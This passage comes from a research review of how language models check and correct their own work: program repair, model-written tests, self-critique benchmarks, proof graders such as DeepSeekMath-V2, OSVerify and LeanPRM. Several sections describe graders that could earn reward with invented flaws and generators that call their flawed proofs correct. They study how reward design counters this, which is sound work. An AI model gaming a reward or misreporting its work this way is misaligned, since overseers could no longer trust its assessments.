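| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Resampling from scratch worked best for the two smaller models, while the methods were statistically tied for the 7B model. Whether repair appears to help depends on the baseline. At 1.5B, repair from test output scored 12 points higher than a single try but 6 points lower than resampling.

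The test output itself (the failing input, the expected value and the value the program gave) produced no measurable improvement over the placebo. As in the Game of 24, seeing a wrong result may not help a model much in fixing it. Arimbur's results by error type also suggest this. Models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer.

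Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*. When the model saw its failed program, 33–68% of its retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% when the model started afresh. Anchoring does less harm if the first attempt is nearly right. In tests that included a second family of models, the loss from seeing the failed program was 14 points for the weakest model and 2 for the strongest. Verma's and Arimbur's results both suggest that repair becomes more competitive with resampling as models improve, but neither comparison of the two methods included a frontier model.

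Even when repairing a program works better than resampling, diagnosing the particular failure may not be the reason. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) examined models that control robots by writing code. Template-based feedback helped more than resampling, but general guidance about the task, or feedback from a different failure, helped about as much. Giving guidance from the first attempt onward achieved similar success with fewer tokens, so part of the apparent benefit of learning from a mistake may come from advice that the model could have had from the start.

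### When the model writes the tests

The experiments above used tests that came with the task. Ordinary software tasks may have none. An obvious solution is to ask a model to write them, but those tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such misunderstandings by adding a false sentence to each task description, such as a claim that the input list is sorted. They left the hidden tests that defined a correct answer unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs and a set of tests for each task, and the system chose the program that passed the most tests. For comparison, the researchers also used the original descriptions and versions with an irrelevant but true sentence added.

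With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the false sentence reduced the share of tasks where the system chose a correct program from 85.8% to 72.0%. About half of this drop came from tasks where none of the 64 programs was correct any more, and the other half from tasks where at least one was correct but the system chose a wrong one. The false sentence increased this second kind of failure in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.3 points.

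The tests explain much of this. In the 32B model's tests, 41% of the list inputs were unsorted when it was given the original description, and 22% when it was given the false one. The irrelevant sentence made almost no difference.

One HumanEval task is to determine whether exchanging numbers between two lists can make every number in the first list even. The program that the system chose found the first even number in the second list and counted every number after it as even too. Given the lists [1, 3] and [2, 5], it would count two even numbers in the second list and return yes, although there is only one. The shortcut fails in this example even though both lists are sorted. None of the model's tests exposed this error, and the system passed over a correct program among the 64 candidates.

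Adding more tests from the same source hardly helped. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, going from 5 tests to 30 did not change the rate of wrong choices on HumanEval+ and reduced it by only 2.6 points on MBPP. A wrong program that fails only on unsorted lists will pass all 30 tests if none of them contains an unsorted list. If it instead had an independent 50% chance of passing each test, 30 tests would catch it almost every time.

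Removing the false sentence from the test writer's prompt worked better. When the system chose among the same programs, its rate of wrong choices of this kind fell by 3 to 8 points, depending on which model wrote the tests. In a separate comparison on HumanEval+, a prompt asking a reviewing model to look for fragile code, without relying on the false sentence, raised the share of correct choices from 77.0% to 81.8%. Adding more tests of the original kind raised it only to 78.0%.

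The researchers planted the false sentences, so the results do not show how often real descriptions mislead a model this way. The models were also small or fairly old. But even with the original descriptions, the system chose a wrong program when a correct one was available on 4–21% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark.

### Patches that pass but should not be accepted

Tests for a large codebase are harder to get right than tests for a short function, because a patch can break something far from the code it changes. Even benchmark tests contain many faults. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark for coding agents, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that earlier checks had flagged. They set aside 73 tasks with faulty tests or test environments, including 32 whose tests were insufficient, so a wrong patch could pass.

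The engineers also looked for the opposite fault, hidden tests that require behaviour the instructions never mention. Such tests can reject a reasonable patch. When they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a patch from the new wording. They kept the correction only if that patch passed.

The 32 tasks have faulty tests, but an agent may still write a correct patch for any of them. Measuring how well a set of tests separates correct patches from incorrect ones requires running it on both. Developers often judge a new test by whether it fails on the original code and passes with the official fix, but such a test may also pass on a patch that fixes only the case in the bug report. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore collects several correct and incorrect patches for each issue and scores a set of tests by whether it passes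 the correct ones and fails the incorrect ones.

Incorrect patches can also help improve the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an agent the official fix and a deliberately altered version, and asks for tests that accept the first and reject the second. It also warns the agent against writing tests that fit only the official fix, since these would reject other correct patches.

A patch can also do what the issue asks and still be unacceptable to the code's maintainers, for example because it duplicates an existing function or changes an interface that other programs depend on. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements of this kind into separate tests. Each of its tasks comes with two repairs that pass the functional test, but only one also meets the extra requirement. A loop that uses only the functional test would stop at whichever repair the model wrote first.

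## Models that check their own answers without outside feedback

In self-critique, which many papers call *intrinsic self-correction*, a model checks its own answer without any outside feedback. Unit tests provide such feedback even when the model writes them, because a computer runs them and may return a result the model did not predict.

In 2023, researchers were optimistic that models could improve their answers by checking them. Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, has a model answer a question, criticise its answer and rewrite it, over several rounds. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, has a model write notes on a failed attempt and read them before trying again. Both groups reported gains without retraining the model. Later that year, a team at Google DeepMind examined where such gains came from.

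### What happens without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to ask a model for an answer, a review of that answer, and a new answer in light of the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision. They tested models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

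| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds, with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

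When the loop used the answer key, it stopped as soon as an answer was correct. Reflexion and RCI, a similar method by Kim and colleagues, had obtained their gains this way. Since the loop never revised a correct answer, the score could not fall, and even random guessing would have done well. A CommonSenseQA question has five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24% of the questions wrong at first. Two different random guesses among the other four options would include the right one half the time, raising the score from 76% to about 88%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with two rounds of review.

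Without the answer key, the models had to choose whether to keep each answer, and their final answers never scored higher than their first ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. On the rest, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Huang and colleagues give examples of GPT-3.5 correcting a wrong answer and replacing a right one when it reviews its own work. In one problem, a host invites 16 people, expects a quarter of them not to come, and so needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the quarter twice and answered $18, then removed the double counting on review and gave the correct answer, $24. In another, Terry eats two yogurts a day, sold at four for $5, and the question is how much he spends on them in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, then on review reported a mistake that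 did not exist and changed its answer.

The wording of the review prompt affected the results. GPT-3.5 was prompted to find problems with its answer, which may have led it to switch options on CommonSenseQA. With three other review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91%, a loss of one to seven questions out of 200. These scores are good evidence that reviewing did not help, but losses this small only weakly suggest that it did harm.

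One task in Self-Refine was to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not make clear that every word had to appear. The feedback prompt then asked for the missing words. When Huang and colleagues reran this with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of words used from 53% to 61%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first answer used 82% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75%.

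### Repaired and spoiled answers

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains much of this. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that a second pass repairs, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

If an answer key stops revision whenever the answer is correct, no correct answers are spoiled, so accuracy cannot fall. Without a key, revision that fixes and spoils answers at the same rates can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 percentage points. A model that starts at 95% loses about 3 points, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones to spoil. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so to improve,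 it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones.

Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests that the stronger model's errors lay deeper in its reasoning.

### The generation-verification gap

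Rewriting an answer involves both judging the old one and producing a better one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the judging separately in *Mind the Gap*. A model generates many answers to each question, a checker scores them, and each answer is weighted by its score. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the weighted answers minus that of the unweighted ones. When the generator is also the checker, a positive gap means the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones.

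Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and four are correct, so its accuracy is 40%. It then checks all ten, giving each accepted answer a weight of 1 and each rejected answer a weight of 0. If it accepts three correct answers and two wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted answers is 60%. The gap between the two accuracies is 20 percentage points. The *relative gap* is this gap divided by the room for improvement, 60 points, or one third. If the model had instead accepted two correct answers and three wrong ones, the accuracy would still be 40% and the gap would be zero, even though the model had rejected half of the answers.

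With weights of 1 and 0, the gap on a question is the precision ceiling minus the accuracy of a single try. The gap can be negative. For example, GPT-4's error rates on graph colourings imply a gap of about −5 points.

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. Base models have had no later training to follow instructions. The table shows results for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K and on small Sudoku puzzles. On GSM8K, each model scored its own answers from 1 to 10 and kept those with 8 or more.

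| Qwen-2 model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The paper calls this growth monotonic, but its figures show at least one dip, between the 4B and 7B versions of Qwen-1.5. The absolute gap showed no such trend. It stayed at two or three points because larger models removed a larger share of their errors but had fewer errors to remove. The growth in the relative gap also depended on how the model checked its answers, and it disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen.

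When Song and colleagues used different models as generator and checker, a larger checker increased the gap and a larger generator reduced it. As with unit tests, a better generator's remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

### An easy check that most models could not do

The puzzles in the last two columns of the table are 4 × 4 Sudokus. Each row, column and 2 × 2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A program verifies a finished grid by checking these twelve groups and confirming that the given numbers are unchanged.

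The Qwen-2 models up to 7B gained nothing from checking their own grids, even though the prompt explained the rules. Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points. Size alone did not guarantee a gain, however. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points from a base of 1.7%, while Llama-3 70B, an earlier model of the same size, lost 0.8 points from a base of 1.6%.

Most of these models had a positive gap on school mathematics, where checking a solution can take as much reasoning as writing one. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudokus. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it.

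Song and colleagues chose Sudoku because solving it is NP-hard in general, while checking a solution takes polynomial time. The hardness result applies to grids of growing size, but the puzzles here were 4 × 4. Only 288 complete grids of that size exist, so a program could solve any of the puzzles by trying them all. Most of the models could neither solve the puzzles nor check solutions, although both tasks are easy for a program.

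An easy check takes few steps, but a model benefits from it only if it carries out those steps on the given grid without misreading a cell or skipping a column. Qwen-2 72B did this only some of the time. The twelve-group program would have kept only correct grids, whereas the answers Qwen-2 72B kept were about 26% correct on average, and the rest broke a rule or changed a given number.

### Training on self-approved answers

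If a model can pick out its better answers, it could also learn from them. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models answer GSM8K questions and judge their own answers, then trained each model on the answers it accepted and repeated the process. The gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all of the model's answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B. For the 7B and 14B models, part of the first round's improvement came only from putting the answer in the required format.

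Over the rounds, coverage with a few samples rose but coverage with many samples fell, so the answers had become less varied. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Suppose it also accepts 60% of the correct answers but 80% of the wrong ones. Then 24% of the accepted answers are correct. If training reproduces that mixture and the checker does not change, the share falls to 19% in the next round. On questions where the model's judgement is better than chance, the correct answer comes to dominate instead. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the model loses correct answers that it used to give occasionally.

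Two further runs support this explanation. The variety of the 7B model's answers did not shrink when Song and colleagues filtered them with the true labels, but it did shrink when they used the 72B model as the checker, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

Other models can supply some of the missing information. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They then used the last answer as a reference for training all three. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on average across three mathematics benchmarks, but here too the improvement levelled off with repetition.

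### Models that check while they think

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer in the first place. Reasoning models are a partial answer, because they can check their work before they reply. Developers train them to write out long reasoning first, and in it they often write "Wait" and recheck an earlier step. The 2023 experiments do not measure this kind of checking, because the researchers asked models to review answers they had already given.

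*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, did after reaching a first candidate answer on five mathematics benchmarks. The models spent between 17% and 48% of their tokens on the text after that answer, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Over 90% of the later passages arrived at the same answer again. The models confirmed wrong answers as well as right ones, and in most cases fewer than 2% of the passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1, where checking after the answer corrected five failed answers, all by changing the format.

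Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on worked solutions that contained either one candidate answer or six. The models trained on solutions with six scored about 4 points higher, with nearly all of the gain coming from better first answers and only 0.3 points from later corrections. Training on more candidate answers apparently made the models better at solving problems but hardly any better at catching their mistakes.

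This method misses any correction that a model makes before it reaches an answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched the full reasoning in over a million samples from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and found changes of strategy in about 6% of them. On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of the samples with a change of strategy and 33% of those without. Models change strategy more often on hard problems, which accounts for part of the difference. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap does not show that changing strategy does harm, since a model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

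*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from models that carry out their intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of words. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one option and then switched to another, and its accuracy on these questions was 34% higher than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model seems to have been rejecting answers that were only superficially attractive, although the accuracy comparison is again between different questions.

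### Where a second look helps now

On some tasks, a model can improve its finished answer by reviewing it in a separate step. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on several benchmarks, including SAT and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In SAT, the model must set variables to true or false to satisfy every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false". The table gives the percentage correct before and after one revision.

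| Model | SAT, before | SAT, after | Last Exam, before | Last Exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and made almost no correct ones wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, revision corrected wrong answers on 22.6% of the problems and made correct answers wrong on 0.4%. SAT answers are easy to check, like the small Sudokus, and these models could evidently do the checking. Together with Gemini 1.5 Pro's success at checking its own Blocksworld plans, these results show that the title of the 2023 paper is no longer true of reasoning in general.

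The rising exam scores make the results look much better than they are. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of the questions correctly, and when revising, it abandoned more than three-quarters of those correct answers. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change and some of the changes happened to be right, which is closer to guessing again than to correcting a mistake.

On other tasks, revising answers without outside feedback can still lower accuracy, as older work found. Zhang tested 29 open models and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causes from correlations. Zhang also tried five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 of the models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the most neutral prompt lowered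 it least.

Some of the gains Zhang reports may be due largely to something other than correction. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but such a low starting score suggests that many first answers were incomplete or that the marking program misread them. In another run, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its limit on reasoning tokens in 650 of 1,319 first attempts. When a first attempt runs out of tokens, a second pass gives the model more tokens to reason with, whether or not it checks anything.

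### Checking or more computation

As with program repair, a fair test of self-critique compares it with a method that does no checking but uses the same amount of computation. Usually, that method is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for *debate*, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses, and 88.2% when they took the most common answer from nine independent responses.

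*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) matches token use more closely, counting every token that a method generates. It tests Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. No method reliably beat voting with the same number of tokens. Self-Refine used roughly five to six times as many tokens as a single answer, but scored exactly the same in five of the six combinations of model and task. With the 7B model, it solved 66.7% of the MATH-500 problems, while voting solved 73.0%.

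One of Mirzaei's comparisons isolates the model's judgement. The model wrote eight answers to choose from, and Mirzaei compared letting the model pick the best one with taking the most common answer from the same eight.

| Model | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, count | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3 | 79.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B | 84.0 | 89.3 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
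| 7B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time. It never used the retries that Reflexion offered, because it judged its own answer correct on every question. At 7B, the difference between choosing an answer and counting answers could have been due to chance, so a larger model, which Mirzaei did not test, might do better by choosing.

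Some evidence suggests that writing a critique first makes revision more effective. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compared revision with and without an explicit critique, and the critique raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 55.6% to 58.0%. Several of the paper's other gains amount to one or two problems. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro raised a model's MATH-500 score from 32% to 41% by telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Sampling a new answer would have scored 32% again on average, so the second pass did more than resample. But their main comparison is with a single first pass, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from checking the answer or from the extra reasoning.

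For school and competition mathematics, most of the measured benefit seems to come from more computation, at least in small models. On SAT problems, the models' judgement of which answers to keep must also have contributed, because a second attempt without any checking would probably have spoiled more of the correct answers. The extra computation then supplied replacements for the answers they rejected. Stav and colleagues did not include a baseline that used the same amount of computation. Voting would be a poor baseline, because a SAT problem can have many correct answers that split the vote. In practice, a few lines of code can check a SAT answer exactly, which would be better than self-checking or voting.

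## Written proofs graded by trained models

The final answer to a mathematics problem is easy to check against a known answer, but this doesn't test the reasoning. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method fails on 13/36, where cancelling the 3s gives 1/6. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, it can learn bad arguments that happen to work on its training problems.

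Many problems require a proof, so they have no final answer to mark. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accepted incorrect proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. Learning to solve problems does not necessarily help a model grade proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for correct final answers. This training raised its score on validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score at grading written proofs stayed at 48%.

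### Why ordinary proofs have no exact checker

Lean cannot check a proof written in ordinary language. Such a proof leaves out steps, and a grader has to decide whether a competent reader could fill them in. Graders disagree about this. They also have to spot false claims in fluent prose, and even experts miss some.

Hard2Verify is a set of model-written proofs that experts labelled step by step. One problem concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The model claimed that every cut must then run right across the large rectangle, leaving parallel strips. The original label was "valid", but a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. The two cuts meet at a point that is a corner of both lower pieces but lies partway along the bottom side of the upper piece, so no three pieces share a corner.

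The rest of the solution depends on the strips, so the proof fails. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined the labels and changed five of the 42 "valid" solutions to "invalid", including this one.

### Training a grader and a generator

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and grades them. To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs with an earlier model, and asked experts to score a sample. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and justified every step, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error or a serious gap.

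They then trained a grader by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The grader writes an analysis of the proof's flaws and then gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

For example, the grader earns half the maximum reward if it gives 0.5 to a proof that the experts scored 0.

This reward depends only on the score, so a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 receives the full reward even if it invents the flaws in its analysis, as GPT-4 did when it criticized connections that were not in the graph. Such feedback is useless for repairing a proof, so the experts also scored some of the analyses. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score,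 so the grader could no longer receive the full reward with invented flaws.

The average quality rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these ratings, and the grader had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so expert ratings would have been stronger evidence.

The next step was to train the generator, using the grader's score as its reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

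0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment's score is 1 − |s′ − s| multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, where s′ is now the generator's score for its own proof and s is the grader's. If the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks whenever the two scores agree, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
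| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that cannot solve a problem gets a higher reward for stating this than for presenting a flawed proof as correct. The reward for a correct proof is much higher still, so the generator has little incentive to give up early.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

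1. The grader analyses each new proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

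In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. The main risk is in the fourth step, where a flawed proof gets a score of 1 if every analysis misses the flaw. Training on that label teaches the grader to accept the flaw.

### Searching for a proof that passes every check

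For the hardest problems, the final model repeatedly wrote, graded and revised proofs. It began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. In every round, the system took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported flaws. The model wrote a new proof from each pair, for 512 new proofs per round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 of its analyses, or after 16 rounds.

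Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other, scoring 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

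The model also judged its own work accurately. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its attempts. These contests had only 24 problems in total. The grader's training problems also came from contests, so it might do worse on research mathematics.

Shao and colleagues also tested a simpler loop on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. Repeated revision raised the average score, and the proofs the model rated highest scored higher than its average proof. The grader supplied the scores in that test, so the contest results are better evidence.

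### Reducing the number of proofs experts must read

Contest graders know the solutions, but for an open problem, experts have to read every proof that an automatic grader passes, and most of those proofs may be wrong. First Proof is a set of research-level problems for testing AI. The Sociable reports that models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems in the set's first batch, but only two held up under expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI's own ten attempts included one that the company had been confident about but experts later judged incorrect.

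Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify to reduce this work. It caps the share of correct solutions it rejects, for example at 5%, and tries to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit. An expert then reads s/a candidates for each correct one, in the notation of the success formula for unit tests, which equals 1 divided by the precision ceiling. Suppose 5% of candidates are correct and OSVerify keeps 95% of them. If it rejects 38% of the wrong candidates, an expert reads about 13 candidates for each correct one. If it rejects 70%, the expert reads about seven.

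OSVerify uses separate prompts to propose errors and to confirm them:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and usually splits each of those again.
2. The *proposer* looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text available.
3. The *validator* examines each proposed error 16 times and classifies it each time as not real, minor or substantial.
4. The system rejects the solution if any one proposed error gets enough "substantial" votes.

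The proposer can raise some false alarms because the validator should filter them out. This assumes that a specific error is easier to confirm than to find. Nie and colleagues tested this assumption with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on solutions to First Proof problems. They measured the probability that the model gives a random bad item a higher rejection score than a random good one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

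The two figures are not directly comparable. People labelled the solutions, but another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the proposed errors as substantial or not. The 0.90 also excludes flaws missing from the proposer's output, so it measures only the validator's performance.

The results for the whole system are more informative. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. Voting means judging the whole solution 16 times and rejecting it if enough votes are against it.

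| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38 | 69 | 36 |
| OSVerify | 70 | 85 | 58 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90 | 83 | 62 |

Averaged over the three sets, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than voting did. Training the validator increased the reduction to 57%. Training did not help on Hard2Verify, where the validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors that the proposer found and could not catch those the proposer missed.

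Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. They also set the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they tested, which makes all the methods look better than they are. In one check they avoided this by setting the thresholds on 100 other correct Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong test solutions and two of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected none, because even a unanimous vote against a solution was not strong enough evidence to meet the 5% limit.

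Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions survived correction. OSVerify can therefore find errors that OpenAI's own models missed, but the review does not show how many false alarms experts would have to read. More serious errors led OpenAI to withdraw three preprints, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

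### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

DeepSeek's automatic labels came from the model it was training, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took theirs from Lean. Their method, LeanPRM, has a Claude model write a proof in numbered steps, each in both ordinary language and Lean code. The Claude model gets no feedback from Lean, so it cannot correct its mistakes. Lean then checks the code, and LeanPRM labels every written step before the first failure as correct, and the failing step and all later ones as incorrect.

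Lean can also reject a sound step because the code is badly written. The researchers therefore used another model call to classify each error, based on its message, as a fault in the mathematics or only in the code. This call can also try once to repair a syntax error. They kept a failed proof only if its first failure was classified as mathematical. The grader they trained receives only the written steps, not the code.

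This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs without human labelling. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these labels and tested it on 200 other proofs. The share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same amount of training on PRM800K, an older set of human labels for short mathematics solutions, raised it only to 60.3%.

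The test proofs came from the same source as the LeanPRM training data, which favoured the LeanPRM version. But it also did better than the PRM800K version on three of four outside benchmarks. On olympiad proofs graded by people, its accuracy, averaged equally over correct and incorrect proofs, was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% for the PRM800K version. It was still poor at picking out a correct proof. When choosing from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

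These labels can be wrong even though Lean is sound. In an audit of 99 proofs from before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Most of the doubtful cases involved faulty code, and the researchers later removed those. Even so, for each of the two most common types of mathematical error, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Claude may have missed some real errors, but the audit suggests training on LeanPRM can teach a grader to reject sound steps.

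On ProcessBench, the fourth outside benchmark, the LeanPRM version scored 74.9 and the PRM800K version 83.0. LeanPRM counts any unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the missing justification affects the validity of the solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think these labelling conventions explain most of the difference in scores but have not tested this.

### When graders make the same mistakes

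Combining the verdicts of several graders can improve on a single unreliable one, but this works well only if they make different mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave the 200 test proofs to GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). Each mislabelled between 20% and 28% of them. All four mislabelled the same 26 proofs, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their mistakes were independent.

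Some of those 26 may reflect faulty labels or differences in convention, but at least one was a clear failure. The task was to prove that a sum of quadratics is zero at two different numbers. All four models accepted every step of a proof that introduced a new symbol in its nineteenth step and stopped there, without producing the two numbers.

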